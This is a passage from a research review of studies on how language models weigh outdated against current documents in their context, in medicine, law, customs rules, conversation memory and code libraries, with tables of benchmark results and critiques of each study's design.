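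The two experiments used the same pair of Llama models, but the larger model was easier to mislead about medicine in one and harder to mislead in the other. The larger model may have done more of what its prompt asked, which would explain both results. Ouyang and colleagues asked for the most current information, which favoured the right answer, while Ahmed and colleagues asked the model to follow a document that was wrong. The current passage could also explain the difference, since a better reader can compare it with the outdated one. Neither study varies the instruction and the presence of a current passage separately. The software results don't fit the first explanation well, because there the larger Llama followed the same instruction less often than the smaller one did.

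A model can answer from outdated text even when the current text is also in its context. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes tests of two Qwen models with invented updates to facts. Both models did worse when the researchers replaced an unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, even though the update was still there. Every answer that this change made wrong gave the obsolete value. Many of the obsolete values matched common knowledge, while the updates contradicted it. In those cases, knowledge from training would favour the outdated statement, and a model with more of that knowledge might have more trouble accepting the update.

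Newer models seem to handle the simple case, where outdated pages are added to the right ones, fairly well. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave three recent reasoning models 144 questions about changing facts. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 70.8% with only the right pages in the context to 64.6% with outdated pages added, a loss of nine questions. Qwen3.8-27B also lost nine questions, and GLM-4.7-Flash lost 7.5 percentage points. Varying the number of outdated pages made no significant difference to GPT-5.4-mini.

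But this success may come from simply choosing the newest page, without judging whether anything in it had changed, because the outdated pages carried earlier dates than the right ones. When the researchers swapped the dates and left the text alone, accuracy fell by a further 7.3 points. When they mixed in irrelevant pages, favoring ones newer than the right page, GPT-5.4-mini's loss grew from 6 points to 15. For example, an irrelevant page might name the artist with the most wins of an award when the question asks about a different group of winners. Choosing the newest page doesn't protect against such pages, and it doesn't help when the only document in the context is an old one, as in the poisoning experiment.

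### Does longer reasoning help?

Users can often choose how many intermediate steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. More steps might help the model detect conflicts between its sources, but might also give it more chances to reason from a bad source.

In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) varied how much models reasoned about questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. One question asks for the most recent award that the computer scientists Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together. Most search results point to the 2018 Turing Award, but the answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. OpenAI's models scored as follows on the 111 hardest questions.

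| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| o3 | 11.7% | 17.1% | 14.4% |

The researchers suspect that longer reasoning over noisy search results amplifies the misleading parts, but the score differences are too small to establish that. Out of 111 questions, o4-mini's score fell by two questions from low to high effort, and o3's fell by three from medium to high. The table shows no large or steady gain from more effort, and Pham and colleagues report a similar pattern for GPT-5. Low scores are also to be expected, because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models had failed in 10 to 15 attempts.

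Using a newer model generation improved accuracy far more than raising the effort setting. On the wider set of 254 questions, with search and high effort, o3 answered 33% correctly and GPT-5 answered 64%. On questions whose answers typically change within a year, where outdated pages are probably most common, the scores were 17% and 53%. Some of this gain may not be real, because the researchers tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions, so it could have seen the answers in training or found them online.

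*SealQA* also reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of the 254 questions correctly from memory, but only 11.0% after the researchers put search results in its prompt. About half of the loss came from questions whose answers never change, where accuracy fell from 33% to 15% and outdated pages can't be the cause. The other half came from questions whose answers change over several years, where accuracy fell from 24% to 10% and outdated pages may have played a part. On the fast-changing questions, accuracy rose slightly, from 6% to 8%. The search results evidently overrode things that DeepSeek-R1 knew, but these figures don't show how often an outdated page was responsible, or that reasoning models are especially easy to mislead with old pages. Another reasoning model, Qwen3-235B, improved from 4.3% to 11.4% with the same kind of search results, though it had far fewer correct answers to lose.

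*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers some support for the suspicion about reasoning. In its tests, reasoning models were more easily swayed by conflicting text, and the paper suggests this is because they rely more on the text they are given. Within the Llama 3.1 family, larger models generally did better. However, the conflicting evidence was deliberately corrupted, so it is more like the invented falsehoods in earlier experiments than an outdated guideline.

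How a model uses its extra reasoning may also matter. Hu and colleagues added a step in which a model first judged whether each page was relevant, met the question's requirements and was reliable, then answered using only the pages that passed. When all the misleading pages were merely outdated, this step hardly changed the results for GPT-5.4-mini (from 64.6% to 62.5%) or Qwen3.8-27B (from 63.9% to 64.6%), and it helped GLM-4.7-Flash by about four points. It helped GPT-5.4-mini far more, raising its score from 43% to 58%, when the pages also included fabricated claims and old news with a new date, and the web addresses were visible.

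Larger commercial models still struggle with real search results. With search and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered 55% of 64 *SealQA* questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 56% and Claude Opus 4.6 33%. Hu and colleagues traced the errors of GPT-5.4 and Gemini across all 144 questions and found that the main cause was distraction, where the model could answer from the right pages alone but failed when the other search results were present. The comparison used only high effort, so it doesn't show whether the models would have done better or worse with less reasoning.

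None of these experiments varies how much a model reasons when given a single outdated document. They also don't include the newest models as of early October 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The most recent model with a published poisoning rate is GPT-5.5, and the poisoning experiment included no Gemini models.

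## Can models tell from dates that a document no longer applies?

A document usually includes its publication date but not the date its advice stopped applying, because its writers didn't know what would replace the advice or when.

Large models use an end date almost perfectly when the prompt states one, and small models mostly don't. Without a stated end date, the large models do only slightly better than the small ones.

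### The same evidence at two dates

Ahmed and colleagues measured the applicability gap by showing models each old recommendation with two different evaluation dates (the date on which the question arises), one before the advice lapsed and one after. The model judged whether the evidence applied, then picked one of two answers. If the 2020 memo on *Chevron* were one of the 50 items, the evaluation dates might be 2022, when the old answer was right, and 2025, when it was wrong.

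The researchers used three formats. One gave only the dates, another added a sentence on when the advice stopped applying, and the third put that information in a small table. The main results come from prompts that did not tell the models to follow the document, so they avoid the main problem with the poisoning rates for large models.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
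|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.30) | 0.42 (0.28 to 0.56) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.10) | 0.30 (0.18 to 0.42) | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.42) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.22) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.24) | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.00) | 1.00 |

The table shows applicability gaps with 95% confidence intervals. A gap of 1 means the model switched answers every time. When given dates alone, the larger Qwen switched correctly on 6 of the 50 items and the larger Llama on 7. When a sentence stated the end date, Qwen switched correctly on all 50 and Llama on 47.

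When the prompt includes the end date, the model only has to check which of two dates comes first and answer accordingly. The large models did this nearly every time, while the small ones failed more often than not. This is one of the clearest benefits of size in the research on outdated documents. With dates alone, the larger models' gaps were a little higher, but the confidence intervals overlap.

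Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply an explicit rule about validity but don't reliably infer validity from ordinary dates. However, dates alone don't provide enough information to do so. A perfect reasoner that had never heard of the change could at most become more doubtful as the evidence aged. To switch at the right point, a model needs to know both the new recommendation and roughly when it arrived. The larger Llama knew many of the new medical recommendations, but the experiment didn't measure whether it knew when they took effect. Its low score with dates alone therefore probably reflects both missing knowledge and failure to use what it knew, in unknown proportions.

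A newer model that has read more about these changes might do better with dates alone. The four models in this experiment are from 2024, and nobody appears to have published the same test on a current model.

### How the large models use a stated end date

For each token in a prompt, a model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. Ahmed and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in the evaluation date, so that the evidence was still valid in the first prompt but had lapsed in the second. They copied the internal state at that date from the first prompt into the second.

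The model's answer followed the copied state. The preference for the old answer rose by 23.08 logits in the larger Qwen and 7.82 in the larger Llama. Copying in the opposite direction lowered it by a similar amount. As a control, the researchers copied the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts. This changed the preference by no more than 0.04 logits.

These numbers almost exactly match the effects of changing the date in the text, which were 23.07 and 7.78 logits. The close match is to be expected, because the researchers made this copy at the earliest layer, where the state at a token reflects little besides the token itself. The swap was therefore close to retyping the date.

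It was more informative to trace where the date began to affect the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. In Llama, the effect was 1.21 logits at layer 31 and reached 75% of its full size by layer 39. In Qwen, it was 3.66 logits at layer 55 and reached 80% of its full size by layer 63. The effect first reached the last token mainly through attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens.

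Ahmed and colleagues then used ten items to select the attention heads (the units that make up attention) with the strongest effect, and tested them on ten other items. Eight of the ten Qwen heads and seven of the fifteen Llama heads still had a clear effect. The same heads also contributed when the model only compared two dates or checked a number against a threshold. In layer 39 of Llama, the selected heads accounted for 39% of the effect in the document task, 36% in the date comparison and 35% in the number task.

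The large models therefore seem to handle a stated end date partly with a general ability to compare quantities. This fits their near-perfect scores when the prompt supplies both dates. It may also explain why they did so poorly without an end date, when they had nothing to compare the evaluation date with.

The evidence for this is narrow. It comes from 20 items per model, which the researchers selected because the model already preferred the right answer at both dates. The tests can show how the large models succeed, but not why they fail on other items or what the small models lack. The models also had to choose between two given answers, and they may work differently when they write freely.

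### When the change is only implied

People often reveal that something has changed without saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how assistants with a long record of conversations with one user handle such changes. In one example, the user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks for advice about a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but the assistant shouldn't recommend it for tomorrow's commute.

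All 400 cases in the benchmark are implied changes like this one. The researchers rejected cases in which the user openly corrected the earlier statement, so the benchmark cannot measure how much an explicit correction would help. The cases differ in how directly the new message bears on the old one. In half of them, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the broken leg.

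Each case has three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). Another is an ordinary request that depends on the current situation, such as a commute plan for this week. The last assumes the old fact is still true, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The relevant messages are among 50 conversations totaling about 150,000 tokens.

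In each cell below, the first figure is the score when both messages concern the same fact, and the second is the score when one fact undermines another.

| Model | Direct question | Ordinary request | Old fact taken for granted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% / 21.5% | 21.5% / 7.5% | 1% / 0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 39% / 23% | 4% / 3.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5% / 9% | 21.5% / 6.5% | 1.5% / 0% | 9.8% |
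| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 29% / 17% | 2% / 2% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% / 25% | 42% / 23.5% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 71% / 55% | 30% / 14% | 55.2% |

Within each family, the stronger model scored higher overall. The Qwen models give the cleanest comparison by size, and their score doubled when the parameter count tripled. Between families, general strength predicted scores poorly, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen came within about a point of GPT-5.4.

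Greater capability helped least when the question assumed the old fact was still true. The larger Qwen recognized 76% of same-fact changes when asked directly, but challenged the false assumption only 4% of the time.

Gemini's lead should be treated with some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. The researchers checked 240 grades by hand, for answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and agreed with about 96% of them, so biased grading is unlikely to explain a 40-point lead. A low score can also mean that a model overlooked the later message in a very long history, rather than that it saw the message but missed what it implied.

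Chao and colleagues also built a memory system called CUPMEM. When a new conversation arrives, CUPMEM has the model identify which stored facts it has invalidated, marks those facts as outdated, and stops later answers from relying on them. The system raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. On questions that assumed the old fact was still true, the score rose from zero to 78% for same-fact changes and 75% for the others.

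The researchers designed CUPMEM specifically for this kind of failure, and it relies on a fixed list of the types of fact it can track. On ordinary requests, it still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-4o-mini could evidently make many of these judgments when the system prompted it for them one at a time. A mark that a memory is outdated is also easier for the model to use than an end date, because the model doesn't have to compare dates.

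A rule stated in the prompt can help less than such a mark. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* tested two Qwen models with a prompt explaining that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones about the same fact. For example, one statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a higher-numbered one named Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer was Kyd. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when given only the updated statements, but adding the obsolete ones lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%.

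The weaker model broke a plain rule more than half the time, with only four statements to read. Small models had similar trouble with stated end dates, but the cause here may differ because Beaumarchais did write the play. The two Qwen models also come from different generations, so the improvement may not be due to size.

### Choosing the version in force

The end date of an official rule is often written in a different document. An amendment typically states which rule it replaces and when it takes effect. For example, a Bangladeshi customs order of June 2013 replaced a 3% duty rate in a 2012 order with 2% for certain goods. Each rate is correct for its period, so a model has to work out which order applied on the date in the question.

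In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. They ran nine models with reasoning switched on. The table shows scores with the relevant documents in the context.

| Type of question | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document is enough | 87% | 88% | 74–88% |
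| Choose the version for a stated date | 75% | 64% | 52–75% |
| Work out the date first ("three years later") | 60% | 68% | 36–68% |
| Ignore a wrong version given in the prompt | 27% | 15% | 15–28% |

Every model did worse when it had to choose between versions than when one document was enough. The size of the drop is approximate, because the two cases use different questions and the scoring is strict about dates. When the reference answer contains a single date, an answer with the wrong date scores zero even if the rest is right. The documents also mix Bangla with English and usually give dates in two calendars, so models might choose better among English-language rules.

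The models did poorly when they had to answer from training knowledge without the documents. They scored between 29% and 46% when the question stated the date, and between 4% and 12% when they had to work out the date themselves. The researchers chose models whose training period covered the newest documents, but the developers don't disclose whether the training data included those documents.

The hardest questions began with a confident statement of the wrong version of a rule, much as a user might paste in a superseded one. Kimi-K2.5 scored highest, at 27.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, although it was the best model at working out a date and finding the matching rule. That ranking may not mean much, since there were only 116 such questions and Claude came second when a search supplied the clauses instead.

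Sobhani and colleagues conclude that a confident false premise can override the authoritative text. The low scores are consistent with that, but the main results don't include the same questions without the false premise, so they don't show how many errors the premise caused. The models in *STALE* had the same weakness, and did worst when the question was worded as if the outdated fact were still true.

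### Sorting search results by date

A retrieval system can also use dates before the model sees anything. Ahmed and colleagues tested a *re-ranker*, a program that reorders search results, on an index with one current and two outdated documents for each question. It takes the four closest matches and gives each one a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{similarity} + \text{recency}}{2} + 0.1\,w$$

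Similarity measures how close the document and the query are in meaning. Recency is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest year in the index gets 0 and the newest gets 1. The value of $w$ is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about one rule superseding another, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an index runs from 2000 to 2025 and neither of two competing documents contains such wording. A 2015 guideline with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.70, and its 2024 replacement with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.83, so the replacement ranks first. But if the old guideline dates from 2022, it scores 0.84 and still ranks above its replacement. The rule works best when the outdated document is much older than its replacement.

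The researchers then had two models answer questions using the selected documents. The figures are the shares of wrong answers, first with ordinary search and then with the re-ranker.

| Questions and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
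| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant, but more than half the answers were still wrong. Without dates, the changes were small and none was significant. Ahmed and colleagues call the percentage of wrong answers a poisoning rate, but it appears to cover all 100 law questions and all 87 medical ones, including those the model couldn't answer unaided, so it isn't comparable with the earlier poisoning rates.

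With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four subject areas and did worse than ordinary search. The researchers didn't measure the resulting answers, but those would probably have been worse too, because models so readily follow a single outdated line.

Some questions need an older document, even when all the dates are correct. Someone disputing a customs bill from early 2013 needs the 3% rate, but a system that favours recent documents would tend to return the 2% order. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that retrieval systems should record effective dates, periods of validity and which document replaced which. Their results suggest that a large model could use an end date almost perfectly, if someone adds it to the old document's record when the replacement comes out.

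## Do stronger models also reject correct documents that are newer than their training?

Stronger models mostly don't reject correct documents that are newer than their training. In recent tests, larger models used such documents at least as well as most smaller models in the same family, although models of every size sometimes relied on what they had learned in training instead, especially in code. An influential 2023 experiment had suggested that larger models are more prone to this.

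A correct new document can look just like an error to a model with old knowledge. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned in training that the baseball player Juan Soto plays for the San Diego Padres. One document correctly says he now plays for the New York Mets, and another falsely says the Chicago White Sox. Both contradict the model's memory, and both are plausible because players change teams. A model that resists misleading context by relying on its memory will reject both documents, much like the hypothetical model B.

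### Larger models once preferred familiar function names more strongly

Python lets a programmer swap the names of two built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` measures length and `len` displays output. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from public Python projects and put a line like this above each one. They then compared the probabilities a model assigned to the original code, which was now wrong, and to a version that correctly used the swapped names.

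Every model preferred the wrong version every time. In Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3 families, the larger models generally preferred it more strongly. But size made little difference in Salesforce's CodeGen models, which had more training on code, and Google's FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend.

The researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked which was more likely to be correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models did so 10% to 18% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models systematically chose the familiar code.

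The GPT-3 models had a weaker preference for the wrong version when the swapped functions came from the projects themselves or from outside libraries. Models have seen such functions less often than `len` and `print`, so the result suggests that more familiar usage is harder to override.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this test on current models. In a related experiment, *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) shows that function names still strongly influenced six newer models, including o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the researchers deleted 90% of a programming task's description, every model still had a median pass rate above 85% if the function's descriptive name remained. When they hid the name too, the median fell to 65%. This doesn't settle whether newer models would still fail the swap test, because relying on a name when little else is available is different from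 ignoring a line that redefines it.

### Using functions that changed after training

The 270 library changes that Ashik and colleagues collected are a more realistic test. They cover 45 functions that a library had removed or advised against using, 128 whose name, parameters or return type had changed, and 97 new functions. The prompt asked the model to write a short example with the updated function. In one condition, the prompt contained only a brief description of the change. In another, it also included the official documentation, with the function's parameters and usage notes.

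With the description alone, 74.64% of the examples used the update, and 42.55% of those ran. With full documentation, the figures rose to 92.87% and 66.36%. The rates for running code exclude examples that ignored the update, so they overstate the models' success. Across all examples in the paper's tables, the share that both used the update and ran was 34% with the description alone and 58% with full documentation.

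The next table shows this combined measure for each model as a share of all 270 tasks. The last column shows results when the prompt also included instructions to reason before writing code, then check the code against the documentation and rewrite it if necessary.

| Model | Description only | Full documentation | Documentation, reasoning and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 27% | 62% | 61% |
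| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 30% | 68% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 42% | 69% | 74% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 24% | 62% | 70% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 34% | 41% | 66% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41% | 60% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 32% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 28% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 14B | 34% | 54% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 32B | 40% | 57% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 72% | 80% |

When models had only a description, success rose with each increase in size in all three open families. Full documentation removed much of the larger models' advantage. The 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder scored within about a point of the 33-billion version, and the smallest CodeLlama scored slightly higher than the largest. The researchers ran the largest model in each family in a compressed form, which may have reduced its accuracy.

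Larger models didn't reject the new documentation more often. When the prompt included this documentation, the largest model in each open family used the update in 94% to 96% of tasks, compared with 79% to 93% for the smallest. CodeLlama 13B also used most of the updates, but its code for modified functions rarely ran until the prompt asked it to review its work.

Among the examples that used the update, the reasoning and review prompts raised the share that ran from 66% to roughly 74%, a relative gain of about 11%. Most of the gain came from the review, when the model couldn't run its code but could compare each call with the documentation in its context.

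Even with these prompts, 195 of the 2,970 examples didn't use the update. In 42% of those cases the model ignored the change completely, in 16% it used only the old function, and in 12% it mixed old and new. For example, when asked for an example of `numpy.unique_values`, a function new in NumPy 2.0, GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. With modified functions, models often called the right function but ignored its changed parameters, while with new functions they more often invented one that didn't exist.

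Another 781 examples used the update but failed to run. Nearly half of these had errors unrelated to the update, such as faulty syntax, and 27% had wrong parameters. (GPT-5 mini sorted the failures, and the researchers agreed with it on 45 of the 50 they checked.)

So most failures don't show a model relying on its memory instead of the document. Ignored, old or mixed functions account for 138 cases, under 5% of all examples. The true share may be higher, because a wrong parameter can also come from memory of the old version. Training data for all eleven models ends in 2023, and a current model would probably write better code in general.

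### Renaming every NumPy function

In *Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle* (2026), De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues tested a much stronger habit in six Qwen3.5 models, the use of NumPy's function names. NumPy is the standard Python library for numerical work, so the models have seen these names many times. The researchers pretended that a new version had renamed every function, either by capitalizing the first letter (`np.mean` became `np.Mean`) or by adding `_v2` to the end.

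One kind of documentation explained the renaming rule. Another, closer to real documentation, only listed the new names and their parameters, so the model had to notice the pattern itself. The researchers told the model in the prompt that its code wouldn't work unless it took the new documentation into account. Each model had up to ten attempts at each problem, and the researchers ran its code with both the renamed library and ordinary NumPy.

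The table shows the capitalized-name results for the four models with enough data in both conditions. The last column gives the share of problems where the model, given only the list of names, wrote code that worked in ordinary NumPy but not in the renamed version.

| Model | Ordinary NumPy | Renamed, rule explained | Renamed, names listed | Fell back on ordinary NumPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 44% | 12% | 1% | 12% |
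| Qwen3.5 4B | 67% | 37% | 6% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 74% | 47% | 14% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 81% | 68% | 36% | 23% |

Larger models adapted better to both kinds of documentation. When the researchers explained the rule, the 35-billion-parameter model kept about 84% of its usual success rate, compared with 64% for the 9-billion model. The 35-billion model kept only 44% when it had to work from the list. But the three larger models wrote working code for the wrong version about equally often, so greater size didn't eliminate that error.

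The comparison by size is imperfect because the 35-billion-parameter model has a different architecture from the others and completed only 90 of the 159 problems with the listed capitalized names. The renaming is also odd enough that a sensible reader might doubt it. Models did much better with `_v2`, perhaps because it is a more plausible change or because adding the same ending everywhere is easier. With only the list of names, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 46% of the `_v2` problems.

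### Telling a model when its training ended

A model might use new documents better if it considered the age of its training data. Wallat and colleagues tested this with prompts alone. They used 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as a player's team, and a similar number of stable facts, such as a person's birthplace. Each question came with a passage of three or four sentences written by another model. A good model should accept a true passage about a changed fact and reject a false one about a birthplace it learned in training.

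They studied eight open models and reported how the prompts affected the six that reason at length. The standard prompt already asked the model to evaluate the passage critically and choose between the passage and its own memory. The second prompt added the current date and the date when the model's training data ended. The third also asked the model to consider whether the answer was likely to change over time. Each cell shows the results for the three prompts in that order.

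| Model | Right answers, true passage about a changed fact | Answers from a false passage about a stable fact |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% → 72.7% → 72.9% | 76.4% → 79.5% → 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama 8B | 83.2% → 82.2% → 79.5% | 94.0% → 93.3% → 91.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 78.5% → 81.8% → 78.5% | 91.3% → 90.7% → 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.5% → 86.4% → 87.1% | 87.2% → 85.0% → 86.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 51.5% → 63.8% → 71.6% | 58.6% → 59.1% → 62.7% |
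| GPT-OSS 120B | 63.7% → 70.6% → 74.5% | 57.8% → 57.0% → 57.5% |

The extra instructions helped four of the six models use true updates, with the largest gain, 20 points, for GPT-OSS 20B. They did little to help any model reject false passages about stable facts, and they made GPT-OSS 20B accept slightly more of them.

With the standard prompt, the two GPT-OSS models were the hardest to mislead about stable facts. But they also gave the fewest right answers when the passage was true and new, so some of their resistance was probably a general distrust of passages. GPT-OSS 20B took the answer from a false passage more often than it gave the right answer from a true one. The larger GPT-OSS model used more true updates than the 20B model and accepted about the same share of false passages.

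The false-passage figures include cases where a model had no correct answer to give up. This was often true of GPT-OSS 120B, which answered only 57% of the stable questions correctly without a passage.

A sample of the models' written reasoning may explain the uneven effect. When the passage was true and the fact had changed, GPT-OSS 120B recognized whether the fact was changeable in 91% of cases and used this to settle the conflict in 63%. Qwen3 8B recognized it in 29% and used it in 25%. When the passage was false and the fact was stable, the larger model still recognized whether the fact could change in 79% of cases, but each model used this to settle the conflict in fewer than 4%. The models seem to reason that a team can change much more readily than they reason that a birthplace can't. However, another model judged the reasoning, and a written explanation may not reflect how a model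 reached its answer.

### Why models accepted nearly all current medical advice

These results look much worse than those in Ahmed and colleagues' poisoning study, where current medical documents corrected 97% to 100% of each model's wrong answers.

Part of the difference comes from the task, because accepting a document is much easier than applying it correctly. The model only had to restate the one-sentence medical document. To use a changed function, it had to choose valid parameters, prepare suitable data and write a program without other errors.

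The prompts also differed. Wallat and colleagues asked their models to judge the passage critically. Ahmed and colleagues reported results for current documents only with an instruction to follow them, so it is unclear how many corrections their models would have accepted without it. But the prompt can't explain the failures in the two code studies, because those models were also told to use the new version.

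The strength of the old habit probably matters too. A recent medical recommendation appears far less often in training data than a common NumPy function, and the model has to state it only once, while in code the model may have to suppress the familiar form several times in the same program. None of these studies varied the task, the prompt and the habit separately, so they don't show how much each contributed.

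### What distrust costs

A model that rejects every outdated document can also reject many current ones. Ahmed and colleagues showed the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the old and new recommendations from the 87 medical questions in separate trials, with the dates of the source and the question, and asked the model to label each recommendation current, superseded or uncertain. It labeled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones.

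The difference between the two rates is only 55 percentage points, so much of Llama's apparent success came from calling documents outdated too readily. A low rate of following outdated text is evidence that a model can tell outdated text from current text only if the model follows current text much more often. Ahmed and colleagues therefore argue that retrieval tests should measure both how often valid documents correct a model and how often outdated ones mislead it.

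Whether this distrust does more good than harm depends on how common outdated documents are. Suppose a system discarded every document that Llama labeled superseded, and that discarding a current document was as harmful as keeping an outdated one. At these error rates, the system would make fewer mistakes than one that kept every document, but only if more than about 31% of the documents were outdated.

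## What happens when a model sees outdated code and cannot look at the current version?

A model that sees only an old version of a function usually writes code for that version. Weng and colleagues tested two models this way, and one used the old form in 15 of 17 cases and the other in 13. Nothing in the prompts showed that the code was old, so a more capable model would have had little more evidence to use. A model can still say that it hasn't checked, but when eight newer models had to finish work that they couldn't fully test, the ones that were better at programming were not clearly more likely to report this limit.

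### Seventeen functions, with and without the current version

Weng and colleagues searched the recent histories of five public Python projects (click, flask, httpx, requests and rich) for commits, or saved sets of changes, that altered a function's signature. They used the version just before each commit as the outdated snippet and the version just after it as the current one. They narrowed 31 candidates to 19, then dropped two that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the tested models, had failed even with the current snippet. The commit changed one argument in 13 of the remaining 17 cases and two or three in the other four.

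In one case from click, the model had to complete a short function by calling `_nullpager`, which prints plain text as a last resort. The example below leaves out some detail and adds comments.

```python
# Old version, shown to the model
def _nullpager(stream, generator, color): ...

# The function that the model had to complete
def invoke_target(stream, color, generator):

# A call in the old form
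_nullpager(stream, generator, color)

# A call in the current form
_nullpager(stream, color)
```

The prompt told the model to treat the snippets as the available evidence about the project and to return only code. Each model attempted every case under five conditions. The table counts calls in the old form, calls in the current form and outputs that matched neither. The last two rows count only old-form calls.

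| Snippets in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 0 old, 17 current | 0 old, 15 current, 2 neither |
| Old version only | 15 old, 0 current, 2 neither | 13 old, 1 current, 3 neither |
| None | 0 old, 1 current, 16 neither | 0 old, 1 current, 16 neither |
| Both, current first | 4 old | 5 old |
| Both, old first | 4 old | 5 old |

The old snippet changed the kind of mistake but hardly affected the number of correct calls, which was close to zero without it too. Of the 28 outputs that used the old form, 22 left out an argument that the current function requires and 5 kept one that it no longer takes. In the remaining one, Qwen wrote its own copy of the old function and used that.

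Many of these mistakes would be noticed quickly, because Python raises an error when a call has the wrong number of arguments. An outdated call can do more damage when a function's behavior has changed but its signature hasn't, because the code may run without an error. The 17 cases include no changes of that kind.

Weng and colleagues argue that the models weren't just copying the snippet, because they never used the old form when given the current one. But a model that always copied would also use the current form when shown the current snippet and the old form when shown the old snippet, so these two conditions can't distinguish copying from reasoning about the state of the project.

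Adding the current snippet alongside the old one sharply reduced old-form calls, and the order of the two did not affect the totals. This is a little surprising because neither snippet was labeled, and a model that picked one at random would have used the old form about half the time.

The task may have contained an unintended clue. Most of the changes added an argument, and the function the model had to complete probably supplied it. A model that preferred whichever version used more of the available arguments would usually have picked the current one. The change to `_nullpager` removed an argument, and Qwen chose the old version in both orders. This explanation is only a guess because there were so few cases.

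### What two models can show about capability

The two models can't simply be ranked by capability, because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is a small open model that specializes in code, while gpt-4.1-mini is a general-purpose commercial model from OpenAI. Neither was among the strongest models when the study appeared in May 2026.

Qwen and gpt-4.1-mini also had very similar results. Given only the old snippet, both used the old form in the same 12 of the 17 cases, Qwen alone did so in three others, and gpt-4.1-mini alone did so in one. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Selecting the cases by Qwen's success with current snippets may also have raised its rate. On all 19 candidates, it used the old form in 15, or 79%, close to gpt-4.1-mini's 76% on the selected 17. The study is too small to rule out a moderate difference, since the 95% confidence intervals on the 17 cases are 66% to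 97% for Qwen and 53% to 90% for gpt-4.1-mini.

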